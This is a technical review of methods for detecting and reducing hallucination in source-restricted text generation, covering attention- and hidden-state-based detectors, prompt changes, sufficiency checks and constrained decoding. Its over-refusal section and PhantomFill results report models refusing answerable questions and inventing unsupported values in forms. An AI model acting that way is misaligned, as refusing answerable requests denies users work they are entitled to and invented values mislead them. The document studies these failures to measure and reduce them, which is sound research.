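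Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and every layer updates it in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among those tokens, and tokens with more weight contribute more. Then a feed-forward network changes each token's hidden state separately. Researchers think these networks hold much of the model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into logits for the next token.

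To read attention or hidden states, an operator has to run the model on their own machines, which requires its parameters (weights). Developers of closed commercial models don't release these, but some commercial services return token probabilities with the text. An operator of a closed model can also have a second, open model read the source and the finished output, and take any of the three signals from that model instead.

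The simplest signal is perplexity, which summarizes how unexpected the tokens of an answer were. If the model gave its *T* tokens the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>T</sub>*, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ln *p<sub>t</sub>*).

If a model gives each token in an answer a probability of 50%, the answer has a perplexity of 2. A source should make the words of a supported claim easier to predict, so unsupported claims should raise perplexity.

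Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested uncertainty measures with four open models and two sets of questions. They compared faithful answers with answers in which a model had planted one unsupported detail, such as a different date. Perplexity had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random unsupported output as riskier than a random supported one, so guessing scores 0.5.

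The signal did much worse when the source contained little information. Ansari and Agrahari then supplied only the top-ranked passage and labeled the answers the models wrote on their own. In the two worst combinations of model and question set, AUROC fell to 0.29 and 0.20. A score below 0.5 means that the signal pointed the wrong way, because unsupported answers were more predictable than supported ones. The models had often filled in missing information from parametric knowledge, which made those answers easy to predict. With a second passage, both scores rose to about 0.75. The exact figures are uncertain because one of the two samples had only seven supported answers, but a one-line source creates the same problem of missing information.

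Perplexity was also weak on errors that nobody had planted. On 875 question-answering responses from RAGTruth, it averaged only 0.58.

### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use attention instead. At each step, they compare how much attention a head gives to the source with how much it gives to the text the model has just written. For one head, the lookback ratio is

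*R* = *A*<sub>source</sub> / (*A*<sub>source</sub> + *A*<sub>new</sub>),

where *A*<sub>source</sub> is the average attention per source token and *A*<sub>new</sub> the average per newly written token.

Suppose an attention head puts 60% of its attention on a 10-token source and 40% on 5 tokens the model has generated. The average attention per token is 0.06 for the source and 0.08 for the generated text, so the ratio of the source average to the sum of both averages is 0.43. If the source had 100 tokens and still received 60% of the attention, the ratio would be only 0.07. The ratio therefore depends on the length of the source as well as the model's behavior. A classifier trained on news articles needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it for one-line sources.

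Llama-2-7B, the open model in the main experiments, has 1,024 attention heads, so each token yields 1,024 ratios. Lookback Lens averages each ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the averages to logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a learned coefficient and converts the sum into a probability. For some heads, more attention to the source pointed toward hallucination, so more attention isn't a reliable sign that the text is supported. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads may keep the output consistent with itself. The classifier needs both these heads and those with the opposite pattern.

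To produce training data, the model summarized 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages, and its labels agreed with human judgment on 97% of a 70-example sample. The researchers trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the other. In one setting, the classifier received spans of text that were each wholly supported or wholly hallucinated. In the other, it received eight-token windows, which could contain both kinds of text. The table shows AUROC on the task not used for training.

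| Classifier input | Marked passages: questions → summaries | Marked passages: summaries → questions | Windows: questions → summaries | Windows: summaries → questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states (layer 28) | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |

A detector transfers well to a new task only when someone has already marked off the passages to check, which can't be assumed in real use. Lookback Lens scored 0.87 and 0.85 on windows from the task it was trained on. Detectors that use hidden states scored higher there, at 0.95 or above, but their scores dropped more on the new task.

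Llama-2-13B has more heads (1,600) than the smaller model, so to transfer the classifier, Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear formula that estimates the smaller model's ratios from the larger one's. On marked passages from the same task, the transferred classifier scored 0.81, compared with 0.93 for one trained directly on the 13B model. When the task also changed, the transferred classifier scored between 0.74 and 0.78.

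The researchers also used the classifier to guide writing. The model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, the classifier scores them, and the model keeps the best one and repeats the process. On 1,000 articles from XSum, the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues audited, the share of faithful summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The paper reports this difference of 9.6 percentage points as a 9.6% reduction in hallucination, but the number of hallucinated summaries fell by 19%, from 510 to 414.

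Sampling alone doesn't explain the gain, because classifiers based on hidden states chose among samples in the same way and did no better than ordinary decoding. An entailment model that reads only text reached 59.0%, but it was trained on about 731,000 examples, compared with about 1,000 for Lookback Lens. The guidance takes a lot of computation, since the model writes eight candidates for every one it keeps, and it can't help if all eight are wrong. More than 40% of the summaries still contained a hallucination.

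### ReDeEP and competition inside the model

A model can attend to the right passage and still write something the passage doesn't support. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B had attended to the relevant part of the source in 77.5% of its hallucinated responses, as judged by GPT-4o. They conclude that the model usually finds the information but loses it before producing the output.

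On one account, two kinds of component influence the next token. Attention heads called copying heads tend to copy earlier tokens into the output, while feed-forward networks in the later layers add stored knowledge. On this account, hallucination becomes more likely when the copied information is weak and the stored knowledge is strong.

ReDeEP scores attention heads and feed-forward networks separately. For each head, it takes the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention and computes how similar their final hidden states are to the new token's. For each feed-forward network, it converts the hidden state into word probabilities just before and just after the network acts, then measures how much the probabilities change. The hallucination risk is a weighted sum of the feed-forward scores minus a weighted sum of the head scores.

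The scores fit ReDeEP's explanation of hallucination. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher source scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones, while feed-forward networks in later layers had higher knowledge scores on hallucinated responses. ReDeEP detected hallucinations on RAGTruth with an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B and 0.82 for Llama-2-13B, slightly above the best alternatives' 0.73 and 0.81.

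These results are correlations, so Sun and colleagues also interfered with the components. They replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random values and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to neighboring components did. The components therefore affect how well the model predicts truthful text. But the researchers scored existing responses and didn't count errors in new ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the components cause hallucinations.

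Their correction method, AARF, comes closer to a causal test. When the risk score is high, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late feed-forward networks as the model writes. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers more truthful than the originals in paired comparisons. Because AARF changes both components at once, it is unclear how much each contributes to the improvement.

In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object that Sun and colleagues never checked whether the two scores really measure use of the source and use of stored knowledge, and that choosing heads and layers takes extensive tuning for each model and dataset. ReDeEP also has trouble with long sources. When *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) applied it to TRIVIA+, a new test collection with longer sources, the method couldn't process 14% to 22% of the responses.

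### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from hidden states. It needs labeled examples but, unlike ReDeEP, no theory of which components matter. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) trained probes on Llama-2-13B's hidden states for three tasks that required writing from a source. The table shows the F1 for finding responses that contain a hallucination. "Tuned guess" assigns labels at random, at the rate that gives the best F1.

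| Task | Tuned guess | Best probe trained on real errors | Best probe trained on artificial errors | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Dialogue from a supplied fact | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Restaurant descriptions from data | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The probes matched human annotators on two tasks but did much worse than them on news summaries. They detected additions more easily than contradictions, which is encouraging for short sources. But a probe trained on one task generally did worse on another. Probes trained on artificial errors did worse than the tuned guess on dialogue and restaurant descriptions, although they scored at least 0.93 on other artificial errors.

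*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that detects hallucinations using an observer, an open model that reads the source and a continuation it didn't write. The probe was trained on the observer's hidden state at the final period. Its F1 was 0.97 to 0.99 on news, but GPT models had written the hallucinated continuations on request, so these figures probably overstate performance on accidental errors. On ContraTales, a set of stories whose endings logically contradict what came before, the probe scored 0.75 and Lookback Lens 0.48.

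O'Neill and colleagues also manipulated the pattern their probe had found inside a model as it wrote. They report that adding the pattern raised the model's hallucination rate and removing it lowered the rate. This is more direct causal evidence than ReDeEP's test of existing responses, because it measures what the model then writes.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports the strongest recent test on real errors. An observer model reads the source, the question and the response once. A probe then averages the model's hidden states over the response at a middle layer, compresses the result to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression, trained on 15,090 labeled RAGTruth responses. Across four observer models, AUROC on the 2,700 test responses ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. Averaging the best probe's score with the score from LettuceDetect, which uses only the text, raised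 AUROC to 0.924.

The best observer scored 0.728 when the researchers asked it directly whether a response contained unsupported content. The hidden states therefore held information that the model's answers didn't reflect. The comparison favors the probe, though, because it was trained on thousands of labeled examples, while the prompted model got one untuned prompt with no examples.

The overall score also makes the task look easier than it is. Six models wrote the test responses, with hallucination rates from 9.3% to 55.8%, so a detector can raise its score somewhat just by distinguishing weak models from strong ones. On GPT-4's responses alone, the best probe scored 0.811. Rathmayr and colleagues also tested whether probes work on unseen models by leaving each model out of the training data in turn, and AUROC changed by about 0.02 at most. All six models date from 2023, so this result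 may not hold for current ones.

### Changing the source and watching the output

Changing the source can also show whether a model is using it. Yeh and colleagues replace the source with random documents and recompute the probability of every token in the answer. If the probabilities shift a lot, the model was relying on the source. In the GDELT example, replacing the transcript with an unrelated one should make "Trump" much less likely as the first word of a summary. But once the summary contains "Trump made the announcement at", "Mar-a-Lago" might stay likely with either source, which would suggest that it came from memory.

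LUMINA measures the shift in a way that counts a change between words of similar meaning as small. It combines this with a second score, which rises when the model settles on a token only in its later layers. Yeh and colleagues take late settling as a sign of stored knowledge. For each token, the risk is

*H* = *λI* − (1 − *λ*)*E*,

where *E* is the shift caused by changing the source, *I* is the stored-knowledge score and *λ* sets the balance between them. The score for a response is the average over its tokens, so it can hide a single invented name.

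Yeh and colleagues checked that the scores behaved as expected before using them. For example, *E* was higher and *I* was lower when the model had documents than when it had none. The method reached an AUROC above 0.9 on HalluRAG, a question-answering collection. It can also use an open model to score text from a closed one. Rathmayr and colleagues compare published results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT responses in RAGTruth, where LUMINA scored 0.857 and their own probe scored 0.818.

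Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, remove single keywords instead of the whole source. In one example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. It picks Clapton, who did belong to the All-Stars, perhaps because it associates him strongly with the label. Their detector finds the keyword that most affects the model's preference, removes it and tests the remaining keywords again. Removing the keyword often leads the model to the right answer if its first answer was wrong, but tends to leave it undecided if its first answer was right.

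With Llama-3.1-8B, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists whose answers the model was known to have learned, and 0.919 on DROP, where each question comes with a passage. It scored 0.747 on school mathematics problems, probably because errors there build up over several steps rather than depending on one word. DROP is the most relevant of these tests, but its questions have short, definite answers. The detector also compares the answer with an alternative, which makes it hard to apply to a summary.

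These methods need many extra passes through the model. Tong and colleagues found that they could use attention to choose which keywords to test and lose almost no accuracy. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) traces backward through the model, without altering the text, to find which parts of the source influenced each part of the answer. The method performed about as well as detectors based on large language models, but it is slow because the tracing has to run for every token.

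### Answer length as a rival explanation

A detector can score well without recognizing unsupported content if hallucinated answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the mean and standard deviation of answer length often matched or beat more sophisticated methods, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

The study also found that a common way of labeling answers favors detectors that respond to length. Many earlier evaluations used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and counted any score below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores about 0.29 and counts as a hallucination because it is a full sentence. When a judge model labeled the answers instead, perplexity's AUROC on one set of answers fell from 0.85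 to 0.58.

These findings don't cover source-restricted tasks. None of the three question sets included a passage, and the labels recorded whether an answer was correct, not whether a source supported it. Length could still matter when there is a source, since longer outputs make more claims. Rathmayr and colleagues measured this on RAGTruth, and the table compares the AUROC of length alone with that of their best probe and LettuceDetect.

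| Task | Length alone | LettuceDetect | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.712 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Summarization | 0.515 | 0.746 | 0.838 |
| Writing from structured data | 0.482 | 0.897 | 0.880 |
| All together | 0.664 | 0.864 | 0.894 |

Response length predicted unsupported text fairly well in question answering but was useless for the other two tasks, and it performed far worse than the detectors on all three. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, the probe's overall score fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

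A fair test should compare supported and unsupported outputs of about the same length, and report how well length alone separates them. Ansari and Agrahari matched their planted errors with faithful answers of similar length. Length alone then scored only 0.50 to 0.53, so it can't explain perplexity's high scores on that data. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead divided outputs into four length bands. Its detector, which uses internal signals, beat an external judge in every band, with AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 against 0.894 to 0.968.

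Source length still affects detection when output lengths are matched. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that on TRIVIA+, every detector's F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on sources over 5,000 characters than on short ones. An operator who works with one-line sources therefore needs results from sources of that length. Those results need to come from a single model's outputs on a single task, so that the detector can't raise its score by recognizing the model or task.

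## Fitting the request to what the source contains

Detectors find unsupported text after a model has written it. An operator can prevent some of that text by asking only for what the source can supply, which takes almost no effort and works with any model. The main options are to limit the length, make fields optional, tell the model to use only the source, and allow it to refuse. Researchers have tested most of these changes, but rarely on sources as short as a single line.

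### A length limit tied to the source

The direct evidence on length comes from long documents. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, asked four models to summarize documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in either 100 to 200 words or up to 30% of the document's length. An entailment model scored the claims in each summary from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared scores across the summary's five successive parts.

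When Llama-3.1-8B wrote long summaries of 8,000-token documents, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Short summaries declined less, and Mistral-7B showed no consistent decline. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the pattern isn't inherent in summarizing.

Having the model summarize a document chunk by chunk and then merge the results also reduced the gap between the last part and the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0. An operator who needs a long output can therefore request it in sections, each based on a different part of the source.

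In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people from memory, varying only the requested length. The share of true claims fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the longer biography contains nearly nine times as many false claims.

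The model made errors mainly because it ran out of facts it knew well. Earlier errors did little to cause later ones, since planting a false statement in the first sentence left the accuracy of later sentences almost unchanged. The experiment checked statements against facts about the world, so it is only indirect evidence about writing from a source. But a one-line source contains far fewer facts than a model remembers about a famous person, so a length limit should matter even more there.

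A fixed percentage doesn't work for very short sources. Vectara's 20% cap would limit the output for an 11-word sentence to two words. A simpler rule is that the output may not be longer than the source. The operator should state the limit as a maximum, because a model may pad its answer to reach a target like "about 100 words".

### Optional fields

Many systems ask a model to fill in a form, usually in JSON, a text format that other software can read. If every field is required, the model can't validly leave one empty. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what happens when the source lacks the information needed to fill in the form. For one set of inputs, Usman used social media posts that included counts of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted.

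Usman kept the input and question fixed and changed only the answer format. Thirteen models answered in prose, in a form that let them answer any field with "insufficient evidence" or leave it empty, and in a form with required fields. The table shows how often six of them invented a reaction, mostly over 40 trials per format.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Compulsory form |
|---|---|---|---|
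| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction until the form required an answer. Adding an option not to answer fixed this for GPT-5.5, but the nine open-weight models still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials. Haiku invented none (0%) on the compulsory form because it refused to fill it in and explained why in prose. That is faithful to the source, but it would break software that expects a completed form.

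Telling models not to infer sentiment didn't reliably stop them from inventing it in the compulsory form. Usman tried this instruction on six models in a smaller test with 10 trials per model. Four of them, including GPT-5.5, kept inventing sentiment in the form, although the same instruction had worked well in prose. Phi-4 stopped completely, and Opus rarely invented anything with or without the instruction.

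The type of field matters too. In a second set of inputs, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. It had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented a value in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quotation, because that was a text field where it could write "no quote available". An operator who can make only a few changes should therefore start by adding "not stated" to every fixed list.

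Some operators can't change the form because other software depends on it. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, includes rules in its prompt for fields the model can't fill. The model must enter "#" in a required text field, so that later software can recognize it as a blank. If the field has a fixed list of options and no default, the model must enter the first option, which keeps the form valid but creates a false value that looks like a real one.

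An evaluation of such forms should count hallucinations and omissions separately, because a single accuracy score would hide a change that only replaced one error with the other. *ExtractBench* (2026) counts a value as a hallucination if the correct entry is empty, and a missing value as an omission if the source supplies one.

### Source-only instructions and permission to refuse

The GDELT test showed that a source-only instruction can fail, but it didn't measure how often. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared three versions of a request on three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters). All three versions told the model to answer only from the supplied passages. The second also told it to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, and the third asked it to reason first about whether they did.

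The models answered the same questions from different sets of five passages. In one set, every passage supported the right answer. In another, none contained an answer. In a third, Setiawan replaced the answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and added four passages without an answer. The table shows how often the models answered instead of abstaining, averaged over the three models and two question collections.

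| Request | Supporting passages | No answer in the passages | One misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 91.7% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Source only, may abstain | 79.3% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Source only, reason first, may abstain | 78.5% | 0% | 37.8% |

Allowing models to abstain nearly eliminated answers to questions that the passages couldn't answer. The largest drop was for Phi-4-mini on one collection, from 26.7% to 1.0%. However, the models also answered fewer questions when they had good passages. Of the answers lost this way, 54% had been wrong and 46% correct. Asking the models to reason first added little.

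Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, which is too strict for a system that must stay within its source. If the passage names the wrong singer, a faithful answer repeats that name. When the models were allowed to abstain, 63% of their answers to misleading passages repeated the planted answer. The other 37% of answers covered roughly 15% of the questions, which is a better estimate of how often the models departed from the source.

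These results look inconsistent with Usman's, because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were tested in both experiments. In Setiawan's, they almost always abstained when the answer was missing, while in Usman's they invented a reaction every time despite having the option to abstain. One likely reason is that Setiawan's form begins with a separate field for the decision to answer or abstain, while Usman's offers that option inside each content field. The questions also differ, and a model may treat a crowd's mood as something it can infer from a count of likes. Nobody appears to have tested the position of the decision on its own, but putting it first is an easy change to try.

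Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain with a gate, a program outside the model that blocks doubtful answers. The gate gives each answer a support deficit,

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*) / 3,

where *A* is the agreement among three sampled answers, *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the source. The gate blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55. The test had 50 questions. Ten were answerable, and on the other 40 the model should have abstained because the source was empty, incomplete or contradictory. The table shows the share of all 50 questions that each model answered when it should have abstained.

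| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Nearly all of the effect came from the instruction. The gate performed worst when two passages contradicted each other, because a model that consistently picked one side scored high on agreement and on using the source's words. The formula also doesn't require support from the source. If *A* and *P* are both 1 and *C* is 0, the deficit is 0.33 and the answer passes, so a model that always adds the same remembered detail, such as Mar-a-Lago, could get it past the gate.

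The gate did help the weakest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, in a second test of 100 questions with no source. That model abstained on 62 questions with the instruction and on all 100 with the gate. The two larger models abstained on all 100 with the instruction alone. Using both methods takes about 22 model calls per question, which is hard to justify for a model that already follows the instruction.

The experiments used older models and small samples. Even with no failures in 40 questions, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the source-only instruction, because Setiawan includes it in every version and Hintsanen tests an instruction to abstain.

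### A rewritten request for a one-line source

In GDELT's item "Joe Biden is traveling to China next week to discuss Ukraine", a title can hold every fact, which leaves nothing for the description and summary. A request that the model can meet without inventing anything might read:

> First decide whether the text contains a news story. If it doesn't, set the status to "no story" and leave the other fields empty. If it does, write a title of at most 10 words. Write a description only if the story states a fact that the title leaves out, and a summary only if the story is longer than 50 words. An empty field is a correct answer. No field may be longer than the story. Use only facts stated in the text.

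A good reply would give the title "Biden to Visit China Next Week to Discuss Ukraine" and leave the description and summary empty. For the request that contained no story, a good reply would be "no story" instead of an invented story about a Florida man and his golf balls.

The 50-word threshold is arbitrary. A program can apply it by counting the words in the source and leaving the summary out of the request when the text is too short. This is safer than telling the model to apply the threshold, because the model may not follow the instruction.

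No controlled test appears to have compared a request like this with GDELT's original on one-line sources. The experiments above support each part of the new request separately, but the parts may not work as well together. An operator can run both requests several times on the same 100 short sources and count the unsupported claims in each output.

### Deciding whether the source is sufficient

An operator can also check whether the source can answer a question before asking the model to answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a source *C* as sufficient context for a question *Q* if and only if some *A*′ is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*.

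*C* entails a particular answer *A* if it establishes that *A* is the answer to *Q*. The Biden sentence is sufficient for the question "When is Biden traveling to China?" but doesn't entail the answer "next month". A source that entails an answer must be sufficient, but a model can still answer wrongly from a sufficient source. A sufficiency check can therefore run before there is an answer, but the answer still needs to be checked afterward.

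The definition permits some inference. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to identify Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the source adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient, although the reader has to know where Marseille is. A source can also be sufficient even if its answer is wrong.

Joren and colleagues labeled 115 question-source pairs by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, gave the same label in 93% of cases. An entailment model matched their labels in 83%, even though it also received the correct answer.

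They then used Gemini to sort three larger question collections and tested several models from 2024. When the source was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, though the balance depends on the questions. On the hand-labeled set, models abstained on 50% to 73% of the insufficient cases and gave wrong answers on 15% to 40%.

The leading models also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the source was insufficient. This happened because some questions had only two possible answers, some sources supplied part of the answer, and the models had often learned the answer in training. Joren and colleagues count these answers as successes. For a system that must stay within its source, most of them are hallucinations that happen to be true, so the study's hallucination rates are too low by that standard.

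Joren and colleagues rejected a rule of always abstaining when the source is insufficient, because it would discard the correct answers models give in such cases. Instead, they trained a simple classifier to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's stated confidence. The system answers only when the predicted risk is below a threshold, which the operator can lower to get fewer but more accurate answers. This method raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone, though it made no difference for Gemma 2 27B on one collection.

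A source-restricted system can use the simpler rule, since it shouldn't give answers from memory anyway. But the rule depends on the check being accurate. Gemini labeled about 6% of the sufficient sources insufficient, so the system would refuse those questions unnecessarily.

Joren and colleagues also tried to train Mistral-7B to abstain. They used 2,000 examples and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of them. The table shows the results on one collection, Musique, whose questions require the model to combine several facts.

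| Version | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the correct answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" in 400 random examples | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" in 400 insufficient examples | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Adding "I don't know" made the model abstain slightly more often than ordinary fine-tuning did, but reduced correct answers by about eight points. Both fine-tuned versions abstained less than the original model. A result from one small model is weak evidence against training for abstention in general, but the prompt-based experiments achieved far more without any training.

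Later work suggests that 93% is too high for harder questions. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, tested GPT-4o with the same kind of sufficiency prompt on 11 collections, and its accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. The model did worst on questions that need several steps or some inference.

Their alternative asks a small model five times what information is missing, picks the most typical reply, and has GPT-4o check whether the source lacks it. This raised accuracy from 64% to 79% on questions about BBC articles. But on the FaithEval passages without answers, it lowered accuracy from 78% to 58%, because the check accepted reasonable inferences. For example, a passage listed the companies that run trains in the Australian state of Victoria, and the method treated it as sufficient to say who owns the tracks.

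When Jain and Garimella told the checker to reject inferences, its accuracy on FaithEval's unanswerable questions rose to 90%. A system that must write only from its source needs this stricter setting. However, a checker that rejected everything would score 100% on these questions, so the result doesn't measure how often the stricter checker wrongly rejects answers that the source supports.

### Over-refusal

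Over-refusal means declining a request that the source can satisfy. A test of abstention has to measure both this error and its opposite. The false refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that the model refuses. The missed refusal rate is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured missed and false refusals in more than 30 models. They took questions that leading models had answered correctly and altered the question or the source, for example by removing a fact or adding a contradiction. Some alterations were slight enough that the model should still have answered. Models with fewer missed refusals generally had more false ones, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates.

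GPT-4o was an extreme case. It answered 4.3% of the questions it should have refused but refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, GPT-4o would wrongly answer about 4 of them and refuse more than 540 of the other 900. Yet it refused only one of Hintsanen's 10 answerable questions, which had no planted flaws. A false refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how close the answerable questions are to being unanswerable.

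Muhamed and colleagues also required models to give the right reason for refusing. By this measure, the best score was 73.0% with one source document and 47.4% with several. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning improved its score by less than one point. Most models in the 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues instead answer too readily.

A refusal costs little if the model would have answered wrongly anyway. Setiawan therefore measures false abstention cost, which counts only questions that the model has shown it can answer. If *K* is the set of questions it answers correctly from good passages, and it refuses *r* of them under a new condition, then

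false abstention cost = *r* / |*K*|.

With distracting passages mixed in, the loss was 2.2% for the source-only request, 8.7% when the model was also allowed to abstain, and 11.5% when it also had to reason first.

Setiawan also tested a check that compares the answer from the passages with the model's answer from memory and abstains if they conflict. It cut answers to misleading passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but its false abstention rate was 49.8% even with good passages. The check works against the purpose of a source-restricted system because it rejects faithful answers that differ from what the model remembers.

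To measure over-refusal, an operator can pair each of about 100 real sources with a copy from which someone has removed the answer. Running the old and new requests on both versions shows how often each request leads the model to refuse when the answer is present, and to answer when it is absent. If a question asks about Biden's travel plans and whom he will meet, but the source includes only that he will travel next week, the best possible reply gives that fact and says that the source doesn't name whom he will meet. A simple count of refusals could record this reply as a failure, so partial answers need their own category.

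## Restricting the output to the source's own words

A model told to use only the source can still write any token in its vocabulary. Decoding software can rule tokens out by setting their logits to minus infinity before the model chooses each token. Since exp(−∞) = 0, those tokens then have zero probability at any temperature. This is a hard constraint, unlike methods that only shift probabilities toward the source and leave every token possible.

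What a constraint guarantees depends on what the software forbids.

| Constraint | Guarantee | Errors that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences only | Every sentence appears in the source | A "he" or "that's why" may attach to the wrong sentence |
| Exact quotations only | Every quoted span appears in the source | Spans may form a false statement together, or omit a condition |
| Single words copied from the source | Every word appears in the source | Any false statement that those words can form |
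| No new names or numbers | Every name and number appears in the source | Invented events, causes and topics |

None of these constraints guarantees that the source supports the output, although all four would have kept Mar-a-Lago and Xi Jinping out of Bison-32K's summary.

### An algorithm for quotation-only output

To permit only exact quotations, the software keeps track of where in the source the current quotation could be:

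1. At the start of a quotation, allow any token that occurs in the source.
2. Record every position where the chosen token occurs.
3. Allow only the tokens that come directly after a recorded position, plus a marker that ends the quotation.
4. After each choice, drop the positions that no longer match, move the others forward by one token, and return to step 3.
5. When the model chooses the end marker, stop or start a new quotation.

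For example, the sentence "Joe Biden is traveling to China next week to discuss Ukraine" contains "to" twice. If each word is a token, a model that starts a quotation with "to" can continue with "China" or "discuss". If it starts with "traveling to", only "China" can follow. Software that checked only pairs of neighboring words would also allow "discuss", because "to discuss" is also in the source. The model could then write "traveling to discuss Ukraine", which isn't a quotation from the source.

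*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) applies this kind of constraint to part of an answer. The model writes a claim and then opens a quotation, at which point the software starts blocking every token that would break the match with the supplied documents. This guarantees that the quotation is genuine but leaves the claim unconstrained.

The software can search a short source directly at every step, but a large collection needs an index. *1-PAGER* (2023) uses an FM-index, a compressed index that can list every token that follows a given phrase anywhere in a collection. After the model writes "Ten", for example, it can continue with "Commandments" only if some document contains "Ten Commandments". *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) uses the same index and notes that the time for each lookup doesn't grow with the size of the collection.

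Blocking tokens requires control over decoding, which many commercial services don't offer. An operator can instead ask the model for quotations and discard any that the source doesn't contain, but this also discards useful quotations with small copying mistakes. According to *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), ordinary decoding can cut a copied span short, lose its formatting or run past its end.

A more reliable approach is to number the source's sentences, ask the model for numbers only, and have software paste in the corresponding text. The developer Simon Willison describes a related design, Matt Yeung's Deterministic Quoting, in which the system copies quotations from the source so that the model can't alter them.

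### Pointers and lists of permitted names

Some older summarization models have copying built in. At each step, a pointer mechanism spreads attention over the words of the source and mixes the result with the model's ordinary word probabilities:

*P*(*w*) = *g* × *P*<sub>vocab</sub>(*w*) + (1 − *g*) × *A*(*w*),

where *A*(*w*) is the total attention on places where the word *w* occurs in the source, and *g* is the model's own estimate of how much it should write freely. Suppose *g* is 0.2. If "China" has an ordinary probability of 0.1 and receives half of the attention, its final probability is 0.42. If "Beijing" has an ordinary probability of 0.3 but doesn't occur in the source, it ends up at 0.06.

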